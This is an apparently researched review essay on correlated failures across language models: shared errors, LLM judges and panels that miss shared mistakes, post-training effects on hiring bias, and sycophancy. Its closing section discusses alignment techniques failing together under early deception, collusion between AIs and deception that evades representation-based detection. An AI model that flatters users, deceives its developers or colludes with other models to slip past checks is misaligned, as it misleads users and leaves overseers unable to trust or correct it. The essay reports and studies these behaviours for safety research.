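Subtracting this probability from the actual result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, gives the residual. If two models' residuals are positively correlated, the models succeed and fail together more often than their abilities and the questions' difficulty would explain.

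This step matters because differences in difficulty alone can make errors correlate, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 45% chance for a hard one, and half the questions are hard. If their failures are otherwise independent, their errors have a correlation of 0.30. Their residuals have a correlation of zero because the baseline already accounts for both models' lower accuracy on hard questions.

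Jo and colleagues analyzed 72 language models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. They treated every answer option as a separate item so that the baseline could also account for tempting wrong answers. Accounting for difficulty made the correlations much smaller on both leaderboards. Some went from strongly positive to slightly negative, meaning those pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

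This seriously challenges Kim and colleagues' conclusion, because much of the agreement they found may come from questions and wrong answer options that would mislead almost any model, as in the example with traps.

### Why a uniform set of models looks independent

The difficulty estimates come from the same models the researchers want to compare. If similar models all miss a question, the method rates the question as hard, so their joint failure looks normal. This is why the correlation among the random forests in the census experiment almost disappeared when Jo and colleagues analysed the forests alone.

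The same thing happened on HELM when the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, even though models from one company probably share much of their design and training. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers.

A low correlation can therefore mean either that the models analyzed are independent or that they all share the same weaknesses. Jo and colleagues proved that the problem is worse when models or questions are similar, because many estimates of ability and difficulty then fit the data almost equally well.

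Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation is right for HELM, but they conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face. When they described each Hugging Face model by two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. The clusters roughly matched who had made the models and how, and did not correspond to strengths in particular subjects, such as mathematics or reading.

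A baseline with more kinds of ability would have accounted for those clusters too, since a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of joint failure. Jo and colleagues also proved that if increasingly flexible baselines fit the data ever more closely, the average covariance left between any two models shrinks to zero. The residual correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero as the researchers added more kinds of ability.

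Data alone can't show how much agreement between models is excessive, because an analyst first has to decide which causes of agreement the baseline should account for. If two models fail on the same question because both learned from the same flawed web page, the analyst could attribute the failure to the question's difficulty or count it as monoculture.

Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose a baseline on theoretical grounds rather than by which one fits best. Researchers should also include varied models and questions, and repeat the analysis with every baseline they consider reasonable. If the results differ, they should look for the reason, as Jo and colleagues did by examining the clusters on Hugging Face.

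### Measuring difficulty with people

Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring difficulty without using the models. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) measures the difficulty of each exam question by the share of human candidates who got it wrong. Disagreement among the models better predicted how they would do on a question, but using it would have defined difficulty as whatever models find hard.

People and models often struggle with different questions. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong.

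*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares language models and people on 500 questions about collections of documents. It measures whether two test-takers get the same questions right and wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was about 0.4 to 0.6 between models of similar ability, and 0.06 to 0.24 between models and people. Gemini 3 Pro and the human participants both got about 82% of questions right, but their agreement was only 0.24.

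The result suggests that models share weaknesses that people don't have. If failures depended only on how hard each question was, people and models with the same accuracy should fail on much the same questions. However, the models in this comparison all used the same search method, which may explain some of their shared failures.

### What joint failure means for users

Someone who relies on several models is affected by their joint failures whatever the cause. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show how much these failures limit voting. They had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. In their simplest model, each AI system has a hidden score for each item and makes an error if the score crosses a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the systems, and the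 rest is specific to each one. If every system is right with probability p, and their hidden scores have a correlation of ρ, then the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

as the number of voters grows. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. With systems that are each right 80% of the time, even an enormous vote would therefore be wrong about 14% of the time. If the errors were independent, the rate would approach zero. The common part of the score could represent difficult questions or a flaw that all the systems picked up in training, and the formula gives the same answer in both cases.

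As with the commercial AI services, the remedy depends on the cause. A model with different training might correct a false claim that the others have all learned, but it can't supply a document that is missing from the question, as was the case for a few of the Colombian law questions.

Choosing models from different families may not make shared errors less likely. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family were more likely to make errors together. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated across families than within them, but two models from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often as two from the same family.

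Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose models. They studied 38 models, including GPT-5.6, from 20 providers and compared their responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the similarity of two responses by how much better a compression program could shrink them together than separately, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters.

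Pairs of models whose responses were less similar in structure also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, measured against a baseline that accounted for how often the other models agreed when they were wrong. The relationship was modest but useful for choosing which models to combine. Groups of five models selected for variety gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other groups whose members were equally accurate.

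Combining different models can easily lower accuracy if it means including weaker ones. Chen tried every group of three from a set of 15 models. On the harder of two tests, a majority vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below the best model in the group. Among models of similar accuracy, though, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

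Changing the instructions can also add some variety, according to a summary of Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a study of 50 language models. Tieman and Markou suspect that they found only a modest effect partly because current models differ so little. If so, a model built very differently might prevent more joint failures, but only those caused by something the current models share.

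## Language models that check each other's work

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Developers use language models to grade benchmark answers, filter training data, give feedback for training other models and monitor deployed models. For example, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an approach at OpenAI that uses reasoning models to find unexpected faults in deployed models from how users respond. Models are cheaper and faster than human annotators, and as models become more capable, people find it harder to spot their mistakes.

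A model that checks another model's work can expose an error only by disagreeing with it. Suppose the first model accepts 5% of false claims and the checker accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, the checker rejects 90% of the false claims that the first model accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it rejects only about half of them. If the checker makes all the same errors as the first model, it exposes none of them, and the models' agreement on a false claim looks the same as their agreement on a true one.

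### Measuring how alike two models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure called error consistency, which looks at how often two models are both right or both wrong. Accurate models often match in this way by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time match on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for two that are each right half the time. Error consistency therefore takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the maximum possible beyond chance. The new measure, CAPA, has the same form:

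κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement.

CAPA differs from error consistency in how it counts agreement. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and the measure uses the probability a model gives to every answer option, not just its top choice. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. With four options per question,

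chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3

The calculation divides by three because two independent models that are both wrong would choose the same wrong option a third of the time.

Suppose two models assign probability 1 to every answer they give, and both get the same 20% of questions wrong. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If the models always choose the same wrong option, κ is 1. If they always choose different wrong options, they agree on 80% of questions and κ is 0.42, but error consistency is still 1.

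### Judges that score similar models higher

Goel's team had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. The judges had no answer key. The researchers also asked the questions in multiple-choice form, which let them measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This could happen without favouritism, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge and will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

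*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference after controlling for response quality. Judges from four model families chose the better of two responses, and no judge assessed its own. Each family's responses did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with a judge from that family than with the other judges. A simpler comparison of how each judge treated its own family and the others made the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge unbiased, mostly because Qwen's responses were better and Yi's were worse. Responses were also more predictable to judges from the same family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

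### Learning from a different supervisor

Developers can also train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, and the strong model sometimes ends up better than its supervisor. Goel and colleagues tested this on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1–3 billion parameters and had already learned the task, while the stronger student models had 7–9 billion. Training raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors.

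Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisor at the start. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, and −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

One explanation for the larger gains is that a supervisor less similar to the student knows things the student doesn't. To test this, the researchers trained another copy of each student on the correct answers. On questions that this copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student trained by the supervisor was right 42% of the time, so it must have learned something from the supervisor's answers. The correlations don't prove that the lower similarity caused the larger gains. Proving this would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

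### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models were more similar. If this continues, AI checkers will become less independent as people come to rely on them more.

Some of the trend may come from the measure. CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so it is open to the objection that Jo and colleagues raised about baselines that ignore difficulty. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is some evidence against this explanation. Measured similarity could also rise because better models are more confident. Two identical models have a κ of 0 if they give the right option a probability of 80% on every question and split the rest evenly,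 but a κ of 1 if they are certain of every answer. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures of similarity, though, so greater confidence is probably not the main cause.

### When two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues studied the simplest version of the problem, in which two models separately classify a claim as true or false. They call it false agreement when both models label the same false claim as true. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They used both the models' yes-or-no answers and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

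With one kind of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the rate of false agreement was nearly the same (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them). With another kind of probe, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35, against 0.42 within them), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% across families, against 8.4% within them).

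Correlation made so little difference because it accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest is the independence baseline, the rate expected if the two models erred independently, which is the product of their error rates. The table separates the two parts for the first kind of probe. It covers only the three families with more than one model, so that every model could appear in both kinds of pair.

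| Share of false claims that both models accept | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the models' own error rates | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total | 9.8% | 8.9% |

A difference of one percentage point is small compared with the range across individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Among models of similar size, the difference could also have been due to chance. A developer choosing a checker would learn more from testing its accuracy on the task and how often it shares the other model's errors than from knowing who made it.

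Accuracy also explains why probes had less false agreement than the models' own answers. When the researchers adjusted both methods to accept the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for answers and 9.1% for probes. The part expected from error rates fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part added by correlation changed little, from 4.0% to 3.7%. Even with probes, the second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

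### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without this knowledge. They used pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error.

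Suppose that two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The check confirms only these six shared errors, so it shows that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%, while the actual rate is 10%.

The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without labels these consistent answers look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method that uses only the models' verdicts can certify more shared errors than this check does.

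The check initially certified 71–98% of false agreements between the models' answers, depending on the dataset. But the models tended to answer yes to everything, which makes contradictions common. Removing that tendency lowered the range to 30–78%. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, it was 5–77%. A low count of contradictions may therefore mean only that the models are consistent.

The check also requires pairs in which exactly one claim is true, and developers would have to generate these pairs to use it in practice. Where labels are unavailable, the probes' confidence can also help identify false claims. Among the tenth of jointly accepted claims with the lowest probe confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims.

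### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

Developers often use a panel of judges in the hope that the judges will correct each other. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error of k judges has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

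n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, n approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers.

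A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a user might not know in advance which judge that would be. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 items, 9.1% of those answers were wrong.

Part of the correlation arises because some items are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Kohli drew ten human answers to each item at random, they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, even though the draws were independent. The language models still did considerably worse.

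Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three datasets and also found that 32 judges were worth about two votes. But the number depends on what the panel is for. The 32 judges reproduced how the 100 people's answers were divided as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people chosen at random did, and their errors were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people.

Li and colleagues also looked for better small panels. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they could always raise both accuracy and variety by replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with weaker ones. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and some of that may be luck, since they picked the best of thousands of panels.

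Averaging can make a panel of judges look more reliable than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an example of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts random noise to 29% of a single judge's, but it reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. The result is much steadier than a single judge's scores but almost as biased. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that an error common to all the judges doesn't affect how much they disagree, so detecting it requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

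*JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that estimates when a panel's agreement on a factual claim is likely to be a shared error and sends those claims to be checked against evidence. Adding another kind of judge may not be enough to catch shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by Jev, a cheaper type of judge, although some of these could be mistakes in the answer key.

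### The limit set by joint failure

Panels with the same effective number of votes can differ greatly in how often all their models fail together. In one hypothetical panel, nine models all fail on 5% of questions, and each fails independently 10% of the time on the rest. In another, nine models never fail on 65% of questions, and each fails independently 41% of the time on the other 35%. In both panels, each model's error rate is about 14.5%, the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.31, and the effective number of votes is 2.6. But all nine models fail together on 5% of questions in the first panel and about 0.01% in the second.

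This matters because joint failures set the ceiling that Chen described for any method that picks one of the models' answers. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, the most that such a method can add to the best single model's accuracy is

P(best model is wrong) − β

A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a good result. In the imaginary example, the second case has the higher ceiling, but a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time there, compared with about 5% in the first case. Chen's results show how much room there was in practice.

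| | Mathematics | Programming | Science (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Every model wrong | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Ceiling for choosing among answers | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |

The programming figure comes from only five of 63 problems. In all three subjects, choosing the best model for each question would have raised accuracy roughly 10 to 15 percentage points above that of the best single model, but that would require knowing which model to trust each time.

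Chen tested four ways of making this choice, using 15 models and a mixture of easier questions. The most successful achieved 9% of the possible gain, which could have been chance. Another method was to give a language model a description of each model's strengths and have it pick one for each question. It always picked the model that was best overall, so this method gained nothing.

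## Ten language models before and after post-training

Models from different companies might fail in similar ways because the companies train them similarly. A developer first trains a base model to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference training, it learns from choices that people or another model made between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method. The last stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

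Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation showed that language models often reject the same applicants, but it did not show which part of their training was responsible. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated this in *Monocultural Biases* by testing models before and after post-training.

### Separating shared bias from shared judgment

The researchers used ten open models from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral. All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics chip. In each test, a model read a job posting and two short applicant profiles and chose whom to interview. The researchers drew the job titles, degrees and skills from real online data and wrote ten tests for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree.

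One of the two profiles came in eight versions that differed only in the name (distinctively Black or white, and male or female) and the graduation date (implying an age of 22–35 or 45–58). Each model judged every version 20 times, half of them with the profiles in reverse order, for a total of 121,600 decisions. An applicant's callback rate is the share of the 20 trials in which the model picked that applicant.

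Bone and colleagues measured bias by subtracting the callback rate of the young white man from that of each other version of the same profile. They measured judgment of merit by averaging the callback rates of all eight versions. If one model picks the young white man 60% of the time and the older one 50%, while another model picks them 30% and 20% of the time, the two models have the same age bias but disagree about the profile's merit. They then calculated how strongly each pair of models agreed on bias and on merit.

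Some of what looks like shared judgment of merit could be something else. The rival applicant's name and age stayed the same across the eight versions, so averaging doesn't remove a shared bias against older rivals. Models may also agree because they favour the same universities.

### What changed after post-training

The average correlation between two models rose much more for the profiles (by 0.377) than for bias (by 0.092).

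Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them in fewer than half of the trials. This standard is slightly looser than requiring rejection by all ten models.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Range across the eight demographic groups | 2.9–8.3% | 12.2–21.7% |
| Variation in callback rates explained by qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |
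| Variation explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Post-training shifted eight of the ten models against older applicants. On average, it lowered older applicants' callback rate by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger applicants. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point gap, while Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 moved slightly the other way. After post-training, all ten models favoured younger applicants, and the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for the older groups and 14.5% for the younger ones.

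Post-training produced no such consistent shift for race or gender. The average moved towards Black applicants mainly because post-training removed most of the penalty of about 7 points against them in two models, Granite 4 and Google's Gemma 3.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo models after each stage of post-training, which let Bone and colleagues see where the age bias arose. The penalty for older applicants was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, and 9.3 in the final model. Supervised fine-tuning also did the most to make the model choose on merit, raising the share of variation explained by qualifications by 4 points, compared with 1.6 for preference training.

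Bone and colleagues treat this as a trade-off within one stage. But the age penalty and the weight Olmo gave to matching skills both grew by a factor of about 1.8 between the base model and the final one. Post-training may therefore have made Olmo's choices follow its existing preferences more consistently, though one model is too few to settle this.

### Whether the base models were diverse or only noisy

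As in Kim and colleagues' simulation, more exclusion can be a sign of better judgment. Only one of the two applicants in each test can get the interview, so ten models with perfect judgment would all reject the same one, excluding about 50% of applicants, while ten models that chose at random would exclude almost nobody.

Noise has a large effect on this measure. Suppose all ten models rank applicants the same way, but each picks the higher-ranked of two applicants only 55% of the time. With 20 trials per model, about 2% of applicants would count as excluded. If each model picked the higher-ranked one 60% of the time, the figure would be about 13%, even with the same rankings.

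Some of the base models chose between applicants almost at random. For four of them (Granite 4, Gemma 3, Moonlight and Nemotron Nano 3), the applicants' qualifications and demographics and the occupation together explained only 3–7% of the variation in callback rates. For four others (Ernie 4.5, Falcon H1, GLM 4 and Qwen 3.5), they explained 24–28%, and post-training barely changed that share. Within this second group, two models shifted against older applicants and two shifted towards them. The consistent age shift thus came mostly from models that had barely distinguished between applicants before post-training, and so couldn't have shown much bias of any kind.

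Part of the rise in exclusion is therefore probably a side effect of better judgment. But merit can't explain why the older version of a profile did worse than the younger one, since both had the same qualifications.

A fairer comparison would give both versions of a model the same accuracy. Researchers could have people rate the applicants, then mix random choices into each post-trained model's answers until it picked the higher-rated applicant as often as its base version. If the post-trained models still agreed more than the base models, they would have to share errors as well as correct answers.

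*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that post-training makes nearly all the models it tests worse at predicting people's behaviour. It notes that if post-training only removed noise, each model's most likely answer would stay the same. A simpler check for the hiring study would therefore be to count how often the base and post-trained versions of a model favour the same applicant.

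The size of the effect also depends on the task. When Bone and colleagues had the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, the eight groups' exclusion rates rose from less than 1% to between 47% and 55%. Agreement in bias rose by 0.117, similar to the main result.

### Narrower writing

Researchers had already seen post-training narrow what models write. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after RLHF on tasks such as writing book reviews, and concluded that RLHF reduced variety the most. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes post-training as the cause studies have identified most consistently.

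The similarity extends across developers. Wenger and Kenett found in a 2025 study, quoted in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, that different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that post-training mostly brings out a sameness that base models already have. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models after each stage. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

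They then fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which were metaphors. None of the examples compared time to a river, but the model often did afterwards. Adding an example that compared time to a sandwich made no difference, and the model still compared time to a river 48% of the time. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to learn it.

The base models gave varied metaphors when the researchers only asked them to complete a sentence. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's answer might, Meta's Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its responses. Base models from Meta, the Allen Institute and Alibaba all most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge, but the Allen Institute and Alibaba models most often called time a thief.

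How much a base model's outputs vary therefore depends partly on the prompt. In the hiring study, the base models got the same bare instructions as the post-trained ones. A few worked examples in the prompt might have made each base model choose more consistently, and perhaps made their choices more alike.

### Assistants that flatter their users

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, is an alignment failure shared by many developers' models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. People giving advice endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time. According to The Decoder, the models' rates ranged from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for Llama-17B.

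Endorsement is sometimes correct, so the researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier test of eight models, the rate ranged from 18% to 65% across models.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. For each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, they wrote opening messages in which the user leaned one way and others in which the user leaned the opposite way. Every model gave, on average, more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. There was no significant trend between 2024 and 2026.

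Sycophancy is a common fault, but it did less damage than experts expected. In an experiment with 1,500 people, talking to a chatbot about as sycophantic as the average model led people with opposite leanings to make more similar choices. The chatbot still gave them useful information, including some reasons against their first inclination. Making it more sycophantic removed most of this benefit.

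Sycophancy rankings depend on the test. *ELEPHANT* found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic model, although another benchmark had ranked Gemini the most sycophantic. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten newer models and found Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic, with Doubao Seed 1.8, GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the worst.

The same model can also behave differently in a consumer app and through an API. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave models from four companies 1,000 disputes, each told once from each side. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82.3% of disputes through the API, but in only 43% in the consumer version. Across the four models, however, the consumer versions were generally more sycophantic.

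Models can share a tendency to flatter without failing the same users. If 11 models each wrongly cleared half of all users at random, fewer than one user in 2,000 would be cleared by all of them. The average rates would be the same if every model cleared the same half. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to compare the models' answers case by case, as Toups and colleagues did for commercial services.

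### Where the flattery comes from

Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three open models that had a released version from each stage of training. They used three benchmarks, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion (where 50% is neutral), and how often it validates or goes easy on people seeking advice.

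| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abandons a correct answer** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Olmo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| **Sides with the user's opinion** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Olmo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
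| **Validates or goes easy on the user** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Olmo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine comparisons. Most of the increase in flattery towards people seeking advice came before this training, as did the age bias in Olmo's hiring decisions. The first benchmark is an exception to the general pattern, because the base models abandoned correct answers more often than the final models did. This may be due more to the instability of base models' answers than to sycophancy.

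*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise finds that post-training strengthens parts of a Llama model that already exist in the base version. These parts carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer, and the strongest of them have more than twice the effect after post-training.

These results don't rule out preference training as a source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the most sycophantic datasets all came from that stage. A sizable share of the fine-tuning examples were written by leading commercial models that had been through preference training. Developers who fine-tune on such examples could therefore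 reproduce the sycophancy of another company's model without using that model or its preference data.

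## AI developers who share alignment techniques

Flattering users is a fairly mild alignment failure. Researchers worry more about highly capable systems that might deceive their developers, seize resources or otherwise cause a catastrophe. Developers try to prevent this with alignment techniques, which are meant to make an AI system behave as its developers intend and not cause harm. If several developers rely on the same technique, a flaw in it could affect all their systems.

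Many developers already share techniques. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call RLHF a default part of training for many language models. They also point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to defence in depth, the use of several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail together. OpenAI lists this as a core principle of its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind invokes it in a 2025 paper when discussing misuse.

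Some of the resulting similarity is deliberate. Leading developers try to make their models behave more uniformly by reinforcing what they consider safe, as Rios-Sialer (2026) notes in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*. Uniformity is good when every model refuses to help someone build a bomb, but the models might also all fail under the same conditions.

### Seven techniques and the conditions in which they fail

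Suppose an AI system has ten protective layers, each of which fails 10% of the time, and any one working layer is enough to prevent harm. Dung and Mai calculate that if the layers fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times (0.1¹⁰). If they always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and a single layer that failed 1% of the time would be safer.

Real layers probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance of some condition, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If it occurs, each layer independently has a 50% chance of failing; otherwise, no layer fails. Each layer still fails 10% of the time. But all ten fail together 0.02% of the time (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰), about two million times as often as ten fully independent layers with the same failure rate. The condition plays the same role as the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs.

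Dung and Mai call a condition a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Some failure modes are specific to one technique, but general ones could cause techniques that have little in common to fail, which makes them much more dangerous to a system that layers many techniques. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven general failure modes.

Three of the techniques are inexpensive and fit easily into current training. RLHF uses human feedback, while RLAIF uses feedback from another AI model that follows written principles. Goel and colleagues tested the third, weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's answers.

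The other four are less established or work differently:

- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

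A "safety tax" is the money or performance that developers lose by using a technique, which may be so high that they won't use it. "Early deception" means that a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims. "Emergent misalignment" occurs when narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. "Hard evaluation" means that judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. "Bad generalization" means that a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations. The table shows which techniques Dung and Mai consider vulnerable to each failure mode.

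| | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
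| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF can fail when an AI is extremely capable, because people can't give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own abilities. Debate is meant to solve this by having each AI expose the other's errors, but it still needs a human judge. Dung and Mai compare that judge to a gorilla trying to follow a debate between people. Representation engineering is vulnerable to bad generalization, because a model trained to remove the internal signs of deception might learn to deceive in a way that is harder to detect.

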